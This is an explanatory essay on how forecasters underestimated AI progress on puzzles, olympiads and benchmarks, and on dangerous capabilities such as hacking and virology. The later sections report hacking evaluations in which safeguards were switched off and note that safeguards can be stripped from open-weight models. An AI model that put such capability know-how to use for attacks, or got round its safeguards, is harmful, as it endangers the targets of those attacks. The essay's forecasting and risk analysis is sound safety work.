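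There is no complete register of bets that AI would fail. Many are in comment threads and private agreements, and nobody records the offers that were never accepted. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard by AI Forecast Ledger, listed only 12 forecasts in August. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true. The scorecard tracks the "loudest" predictions, so it has the same bias as Taylor's collection.

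Without a register of these bets, nobody can calculate what share the doubters have lost, or whether they lost more often than their odds implied. Forecasting tournaments are good evidence that many capable forecasters underestimated AI on benchmarks, but they do not show how often a person who offers 9:1 against AI solving a puzzle is wrong. Tournament forecasters mostly predict scores on well-known benchmarks, whereas a doubter picks a task because it looks hard for AI, and chooses when to bet and at what odds.

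Future records should be better, at least for benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to question its expert panel every month through 2028, so it can compare the same groups' forecasts with results over several years. A similar record for puzzle bets would have to log each offer when someone makes it, including offers that nobody accepts.

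## Which features of a task went with surprise

A log of every offer would also help show what surprising tasks have in common. Until someone keeps one, the best method is to compare individual cases, such as the 12 in the table.

| Task | Can a program check it? | Text only? | Steps | Could anyone try to elicit it? | Prize or laboratory effort? | Is one success in many tries enough? | Did AI do it? |
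|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a short text | Yes | Yes | About 80 characters | Yes | No | In practice, yes | At once |
| Read ASCII art | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | No | Unclear | Mostly not |
| Draw five odd scenes | No | No | Few | Prompts fixed | Laboratories | Yes, one picture in ten | By the deadline |
| Rewrite 12 symbols | Yes | Yes | 6 on average | Yes | $10,000 prize | No, 45 of 50 | Within days |
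| Arrange coloured stones | Yes | Yes | 9–25 stones | Prompts fixed | No | No | By the deadline |
| Gold in mathematics | Mostly not | Yes | Hours of work | No | Laboratories | No | In the last contest that counted (surprise) |
| Gold in informatics | Yes | Yes | Hours of work | No | Laboratories | Yes, 50 submissions | Just late for one deadline, early for two (surprise) |
| 85% on ARC's first version | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes | Both | Two attempts | 18 months before the median forecast (surprise) |
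| Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Yes | No | About 112,000 in one run | Limited scaffold | Both laboratories and hobbyists | Yes | Six months early |
| Match a top Slay the Spire 2 player | Yes | Yes | About 800 per run | Limited scaffold | Some research | No | Not yet |
| Load and unload a dishwasher | No | No | Minutes of movement | No | Companies | No | Probably not |
| Finish Zelda with little practice | Yes | No | Many hours of play | No expert help | Nobody | Yes | Open until 2033 |

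Only the two olympiads and ARC count as surprises. AI also succeeded at five other tasks, but the forecasters had given it more than a 25% chance or had stated no probability.

### Checkable answers and new training methods

Bettors and developers both like answers that a program can check, since these leave less to argue about and give models something to practise on. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a September 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, explains that reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, rewards a model when its final answer is right, so it needs an objective way to judge answers. In mathematics and programming, software can often produce new problems together with an answer key.

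The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, fits this explanation, because hidden tests score each program. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with a version of o1 that used a hand-designed strategy for choosing which solutions to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 later did better on the same problems without that strategy and passed the gold threshold of about 360 points. During training, o3 had learned to write simple brute-force programs to check its output.

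Other cases do not fit this pattern. People had to judge the pictures in the composition bet and the answers to Bryan Caplan's economics exams, yet AI did well at both. FrontierMath's answers are checkable, but Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved to "No". Chess has always been easy to score, but Levy still won his bets. Checkable answers may bring success sooner, but a forecaster cannot tell from them how soon. The answer key can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists a June revision that corrected 123 of the 290 problems then in the benchmark's first three tiers.

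If a new training method arrives while a bet is running, the doubter's reasons may no longer apply. This happened to the forecasts about stones, ARC and both olympiads when reasoning models arrived. o1-preview solved every text puzzle that Understanding AI had used in earlier articles. In a new test, a script generated long stories about people moving marbles between jars, and the model had to work out how many ended up in each. GPT-4o could follow about 50 steps but not 70. The o1 models managed up to 200 and made many mistakes at 250.

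However, a new method is neither necessary nor sufficient for a surprise. Entrants won Taelin's prize with models that were already public. Go programmers got a much better method in 2006, nine years into Tromp's bet, and Tromp still won. Reasoning training improved some abilities far more than others. o1-preview had this training but often suggested illegal chess moves, while GPT-4o's moves were usually legal.

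### Bad formats and untried prompts

Some failures came from how a model received or stored information. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed how the software handled its memory, so anyone who had seen only the first score would have underestimated the model. The ASCII art failures don't fit this explanation, because the models Chong tested did almost as badly when they received the art as images. The chess failures are harder to classify. Understanding AI tried drawing the board in typed characters for o1-preview, and it didn't help, but this may only have replaced one bad format with another.

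Even experienced testers can miss an ability because they haven't tried the right prompt. In March 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro a set of unsolved research problems, and it solved none. Two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, then got the same model to solve one, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI reproduced the success with its own software, and three other models also solved the problem there at least some of the time. Similarly, Berman, another outsider, led ARC's public leaderboard with a program search much like Greenblatt's, which he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*.

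Repeated attempts help less than these cases suggest. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes ten problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in earlier runs. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on each problem 100 more times, for a total of 132 attempts per problem, and it solved none of them. After 132 failures on a problem, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 2%.

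A single successful prompt, on any model in any year, could refute Taelin's claim that GPTs would never solve his puzzle. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of finding a prompt that works, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. A narrower claim can hold, as one did about Claude Opus 4.6 and the Ancient Greek homework.

Jessica Taylor's forecast in *2023 in AI predictions* had the opposite logical form, because a single unsolved puzzle would have proved her right. A bet that AI will fail at something is safer than a bet that every attempt at one particular thing will fail.

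### One success in eleven

The verdict can also depend on how many attempts count. Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician, wrote one of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. According to Garry’s List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* (2026), he tested the problem on an OpenAI model to make sure existing AI would fail, and in July 2025 he called AI "a very advanced calculator".

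In March 2026 Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on the problem once and then ten more times. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that one of the extra runs solved it, which no model had done before. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* divides the solution into seven steps and gives each run a point for every step it found and half a point for every step it partly found. The ten failed runs averaged 2.2 points. Every run at least partly found the first two steps, but only the successful one fully found the last, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation. Three of the failed runs ended in numerical guesses, all between 6.4% and 6.8% too high.

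The scores are rough. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude's help, and some totals do not match its own table of steps. The number of correct answers is clear, but the verdict still depends on the rule:

| Rule | Verdict on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Correct in at least one of 11 runs | Succeeded |
| Correct in Epoch AI's original run | Failed |
| Correct in most runs | Failed |
| Correct in 90% of runs, as in Taelin's contest | Failed |

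If the model's true success rate is one in 11, a forecaster who knows this should give it a 65% chance of at least one success in 11 runs and a 9% chance on any single run. The 65% figure matters more if one success could do serious harm, and the 9% figure matters more if someone needs to rely on the answer. The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in 11 runs is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 41%.

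An overall score can hide this variation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four of the same problems in both. Informatics contestants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem and learn whether each one worked. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model that reached gold level on the 2025 problems by refining its solutions over 50 submissions.

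Naskręcki thought the ten failures showed how fragile the model's reasoning still was, but he also wrote that such "early birds" usually come shortly before a radical improvement. His second point has held up well for the benchmark as a whole. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers in March, and Todd puts AI's FrontierMath score at 94% by September.

### What held out longer

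A long task is hard if one mistake ruins it, as in Taelin's puzzle. But Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps, because a mistake in that game usually only delays the player. A forecaster should therefore consider both the number of steps and whether the player can recover from mistakes.

Unfamiliar settings are not enough to defeat AI either, as GPT-6 Astra showed on ARC-AGI-3. But those games are short, and Pokémon is long but famous. Slay the Spire 2 and the Zelda forecast combine long play with limited knowledge of the game, and AI has not yet met either standard. The programmer vjeux has set a milder test of this combination, offering $10,000 for an AI that beats the game Gambonanza without prior knowledge. vjeux beat it in about two hours on a first, casual attempt.

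Doubters were right for a while about tasks that required fine visual detail. DALL-E 3 could not put a bell on a llama's tail in January 2024, but GPT-4o drew all five of the bet's scenes in June 2025. Models still could not read Chong's ASCII art in 2026.

AI has been slower to succeed at physical tasks. In 2022 a reader who worked with robots responded to Barnett and Besiroglu's offer by predicting that neither Olympiad gold nor the dishwasher robot would arrive by 2030. AI won gold three years later, but no robot had clearly met the dishwasher milestone by the 2026 deadline. Waymo's driverless taxis are an exception, though they operate only in selected areas. Including a physical task also does little to protect someone betting against AI when the bet covers other tasks. Traders on Manifold gave Barnett and Besiroglu a 1.9% chance of winning the version of their bet that runs to 2030,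 since the pair could lose on written tests alone.

Nobody has seriously attempted the Zelda task, so a failure is likely whatever AI can do. But general progress may carry over to a task nobody is working on, so a lack of effort doesn't make a bet on failure safe. o1 solved most of Taylor's private stone puzzles, which its developers had no reason to work on. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that OpenAI entered the 2025 informatics olympiad with a group of general-purpose models, none specially trained for it, the best of which had just won gold in mathematics, and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

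### Games, contests and useful work

In an online debate in 2025, a sceptic accepted that AI had often beaten expectations at games and other narrow tests, but argued that the optimists had been wrong about useful work. Cruise had closed its self-driving car business, and several companies had tried and failed to automate factory work. The sceptic's side could also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who predicted in 2016 that AI would overtake radiologists within about five years, yet radiologists were still in demand.

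A software engineer who had once competed in the informatics olympiad reported losing a bet that AI would not win gold there before 2027. The loss came about 20 months before the deadline. The rules of the market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, allowed AI the same time as the students and unlimited computing, but banned the internet and any training data uploaded after the contest. At one point the market put the chance of an AI gold at 86%, contrary to the engineer's view.

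Who won these bets depended on the deadline. Manifold's markets took their official date, 3 February 2025, from Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), which based it on OpenAI's paper about o3. Doubters therefore won Manifold's market on gold before 2025 by about five weeks. Traders in the market on gold before 2026 overlooked the paper until April, when Manifold resolved that market to "Yes". The Metaculus crowd's median date was in late November 2025, and it gave only a 25% chance of a date before 1 March, so the result was narrowly a surprise.

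The February date is debatable. OpenAI tested o3 on the 2024 problems after the contest, using a version with newer training data than the one in the paper's other programming tests. If some of that data came from after the contest, the result broke the market's rules. AI would have met the two later deadlines anyway, because OpenAI's system reached gold level in the 2025 contest itself.

The sceptic had already conceded that AI did well in contests, so the lost bet does not refute their view. The engineer also said that AI tools were useful in their own work, which is more relevant to the dispute, but the sceptic wanted economic data or a scientific study to support that.

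Forecasting surveys provide mixed evidence. Respondents to the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were close on most benchmarks but underestimated practical use, expecting only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. Todd reports a similar underestimate from his panel, where most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%. Epoch AI also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's contrasting view that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics do.

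Revenue and use do not measure how much work AI replaces or speeds up. As the sceptic pointed out, video games earn a lot of money without automating any labour. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the sceptic's contrast applies to some famous promises about driverless cars and radiology, but not to recent survey forecasts of revenue and use.

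Ajeya Cotra's forecasts also give mixed support. For 2025 she overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, which she called the reverse of the conventional wisdom on Planned Obsolescence. Her 2026 forecasts fit the contrast better. In August she judged that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics. She had given an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100. She thought the party was unclear and the wedding still far off, because an AI agent's lapses in reliability and judgment would do real damage in a project of that size.

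In 2024, by contrast, o1 took 35 seconds to seat 15 wedding guests at five tables while respecting all their stated preferences. The puzzle listed all its constraints, whereas an actual wedding planner has to find a venue, negotiate with caterers and keep track of replies.

Cotra warned on Planned Obsolescence that easily specified tasks favour AI. The warning applies to every case in the table, because a bet needs written rules. Few people bet on work whose success is hard to define, so AI may master work in general more slowly than these cases suggest.

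### What a dozen cases can support

All three surprises were on text tasks, but so were eight of the 12 cases. Three cases picked at random would all be text tasks 25% of the time. The table compares six features, so at least one such match could easily arise by chance even if none of the features matters. The cases are also hand-picked, and famous upsets are easier to find than dull failures. Several features also tend to occur together. Text tasks often have checkable answers, and laboratories work on them partly for that reason, so 12 cases are not enough to tell which feature is responsible.

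Larger sets of forecasts, including those from the 2022 tournament and the Metaculus tournament, confirm that people have often underestimated AI on benchmarks, most of which consist of text problems with checkable answers. Todd found the largest errors in mathematics, but errors in programming were also large. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast on his panel, and it reached 53% a year earlier.

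Forecasters can overcorrect for a pattern they know about. Some respondents to the survey about 2025 expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because its software repair tasks suited reasoning models and laboratories were optimising for the test. The median forecast of 88% was about seven points too high. The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because many respondents thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, according to Epoch AI.

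These larger sets don't record whether outsiders could try their own prompts, whether one success in many tries was enough, or whether a bad format caused the early failures, so the evidence for those features comes only from individual cases. Forecasters may also do as well by extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in its 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that did this. But that comparison covered every subject in the tournament, including many quantities that change slowly, so it is weak evidence of how the rule would do on a new puzzle with no trend to extend.

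## What the record implies for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in hacking much as they had in mathematics, and extending the current trend would have helped them. Their record on biological weapons is mixed. Experts expected AI to pass a hard virology test years later than it did, but forecasters also expected AI to help beginners succeed in a real laboratory far more than it did. These forecasts are a more direct guide than bets on puzzles to how far to trust predictions about dangerous capabilities.

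### Hacking

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. The best AI score was 35% when AI Digest surveyed people for their 2025 forecasts. The median forecast for the end of that year was 62%, and the best score reached 82%.

Epoch AI found another likely reason for the error, besides the expectation that laboratories would keep quiet about high scores. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in scores. The expectation that laboratories would keep quiet was a forecast about publicity rather than ability. It does not reassure anyone worried about attacks, because a model can be dangerous whether or not its maker publishes the score.

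The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures hacking skill by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the recorded or estimated time a human expert needs to complete it. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated time for this measure to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026.

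The difference becomes large within a year. Under the institute's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After a year, that would rise to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Two models the institute tested soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from even the faster trend.

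Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and warned that it was unusually good at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two claims separately. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

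The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at more than three and a half times the 2025 rate. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked.

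AI models beat the hardest test so far in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had expected the new test to go unbeaten "for a lot longer". That expectation can't be scored because it had no date or probability, but it came from the people who built the test.

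The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team monitored the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, but none of those in the top category.

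### Forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings

AI Digest also asked in its survey whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its models. OpenAI rated the danger on four levels, from low to critical.

| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
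| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No ruling | – |

The average score over the three settled questions is 0.26, about the same as for someone who always answers 50%. None of the three was a surprise in the sense used here, although the forecast on weapons came close. Metaculus's community forecast for the weapons question was 27% when six people had answered and 40% when nine had.

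A model could earn the high rating on weapons by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were right to doubt the first but underestimated the second, which GPT-5.2 seems to have achieved.

Ajeya Cotra judged on Planned Obsolescence that she "did fine" on the risk ratings in the same survey.

These questions relied on a risk scale controlled by the company whose models were being assessed, a weakness the puzzle bets mostly avoided. AI Digest notes that OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, while the forecasts were still open. The new version dropped persuasion, so nobody could settle the question about it.

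### A virology test, years early

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well people or models troubleshoot laboratory experiments on viruses. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

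The median expert had also estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched the top virologists.

The two findings together don't establish that the risk has quintupled. The experts were asked to imagine AI reaching this score by early 2026, which most of them thought unlikely. Some may have reasoned that if it happened so soon, AI must be advancing rapidly in every other respect too, including practical help. In that case the 1.5% also depends on those other advances, and only the score has been reached. SecureBio, which worked with the institute on the comparison, still called the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*.

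The experts thought precautions would remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### The opposite error in the laboratory

Answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading language models without their usual safety filters, while the rest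 had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three of the trial's core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict these success rates (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table also includes the figures the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

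| Forecaster | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

If the median forecast had been right, about 21 people with AI would have finished instead of four. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, since their forecast for people without AI was also far too high.

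It is less certain that forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Their median figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. So few people finished that the trial is compatible with anything from a three-quarters fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. An analysis pooling all five of the trial's tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, again with a wide range. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The trial refutes the forecast that a quarter of beginners would succeed with AI, but its results are consistent with a modest or even fairly large benefit.

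Beginners gained much more on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with language models were about four times as accurate as people without them on questions and computer-based tasks in biology.

### What carries over from the puzzles

Parts of a dangerous task can resemble a puzzle in that success can be checked. A program can check whether a model has broken into a test network, and virology questions have an answer key. Forecasters underestimated AI on both, as they had on mathematics and programming. Someone forecasting a similar test should therefore be wary of a low probability based mainly on how hard the test looks.

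First results also understate what a model can do, as they did in Taelin's contest and on ARC. When the AI Security Institute measures task length, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old models with new ones. It allowed up to 100 million on its simulated networks and found that performance would probably keep improving with more. A later version of Mythos Preview broke into a second network in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before.

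A 30% success rate can be enough to do harm, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But defenders may notice the first failure, so an attacker can't count on getting five attempts.

Laboratories also know things that forecasters don't, as traders found before the 2025 Olympiad. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level on its risk scale for hacking. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. Outsiders learned of it quickly only because the company chose to tell them.

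### Where the comparison fails

A model can solve a puzzle just by giving the answer, but someone who wants to cause an epidemic must also do physical work. Much of that work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, which would make a model less useful to them than its test scores imply.

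There are also far fewer tests. Anyone can try a new model on a word puzzle within minutes, but the laboratory trial took eight weeks and required a specially equipped building, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures allow for very little progress by 2030, and could easily be the same mistake that forecasters made with mathematics in 2021.

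A high score on a hacking test can overstate the likely harm, because criminals have to want the ability and be able to use it. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw plenty of evidence in September that attackers use AI to write deceptive emails and copy websites, but he had not yet seen an increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. He attributes this to criminals still earning enough from old flaws that nobody has fixed. If he is right, such attacks could rise quickly once those old flaws become scarce, and the lack of an increase so far is weak evidence about what the models can do.

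### Do accurate forecasters worry more or less?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 settled short-term questions with the probabilities they had given to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show a shared view of long-term dangers among the most accurate forecasters that others could adopt.

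This does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-term risk. The settled questions were not only about AI, and there were so few that luck would hide a weak connection. But neither people who think the danger is large nor those who think it is small can cite the tournament as evidence that the best forecasters agree with them.

Parry and colleagues found only a slight difference in their smaller group. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.18% among the fifth who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Few people changed their estimates much after learning the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 kept the same estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

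### When 5% and 20% lead to different decisions

Suppose a government can spend 1 unit of money to prepare for a dangerous capability, and will lose 15 units if the capability arrives and the government is unprepared. Assume for simplicity that preparation prevents the whole loss. If the capability arrives with probability p, the expected loss from not preparing is 15p, so preparing is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/15, or about 6.7%.

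| Probability | Average cost of waiting | Cost of preparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 1 | Wait |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | Prepare |

If the true probability is 20% but the forecast is 5%, the government waits and loses 3 on average, when acting would have limited the loss to 1. Superforecasters made errors at similarly low probabilities in 2022, when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold.

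The Brier score barely penalises a forecast of 5% for an event with a true probability of 20%. The error worsens the expected score by 0.15², or 0.0225. A forecast of 50% for an event with a true probability of 65% gets the same penalty, even though the government should prepare at either probability. Someone who picks advisers by their average score could therefore choose one who is very good in the middle of the range but unreliable at the low probabilities where the decision changes.

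Low probabilities are also hard to check against experience. If a forecaster correctly gives 5% to each of ten independent events, there is a 60% chance that none happens. If the true probability is 20%, there is still an 11% chance that none does. The problem is much worse for rarer events. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. She would have to make 200 such forecasts to expect one of the events to occur.

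### False alarms

Preparation isn't always as cheap as the example suggests. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 13.3%. At a probability of 20%, four out of five preparations will also turn out to be unnecessary, and people may pay less attention to the next warning. If each false alarm adds a cost, c, in lost trust, preparing costs 1 + 0.8c on average, which is less than 3 as long as c is below 2.5. For a government that has already raised several false alarms, c might well be higher than that.

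The reaction to Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell whether an alarm was false. Officials in several countries met with banks to discuss the danger, and the White House considered new rules on releasing models. By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still had to direct such models and check their output.

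These were fair observations about the first few weeks. But Epoch AI found in June that the jump in exploitation was real, and by December two newer models could get through a much better defended network without human help. In the weeks after the release, the organisations with access were also using the model to fix their own software, which may be why those weeks were quiet.

### Practices that the record supports

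Forecasters should state their odds and the test conditions in advance. The disputes over ARC and GPT-4's multiplication arose because people had not agreed how much help was allowed. For hacking, the conditions should cover the number of attempts, the compute budget, the tools, whether the safeguards are on, and whether anyone is defending the network. An outside body should judge the result on a scale the developer cannot change partway through.

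A forecaster should usually give two probabilities, one for a model's default performance and one for its elicited performance. Safeguards can create a large difference between the two, but people can remove safeguards from a model whose weights are public. In its 2025 hacking tests, the AI Security Institute found that models with public weights were six to ten months behind the leading models, and it has since measured shorter lags.

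Test builders need to keep some problems private and replace them often. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Fresh problems also help when a test becomes too easy to separate models. Some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored close to the maximum on the tests then available. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described the same difficulty across the field in July.

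Finally, governments should set dates for reviewing a forecast well before AI gets near the danger point, and allow for the trend to speed up. Suppose a country needs a year to prepare, and plans to start when models can do tasks a quarter as long as dangerous ones. The remaining two doublings would take 16 months at the doubling time the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, but just over nine months at its estimate three months later. Starting at an eighth of the dangerous length would leave 14 months even at the faster rate.
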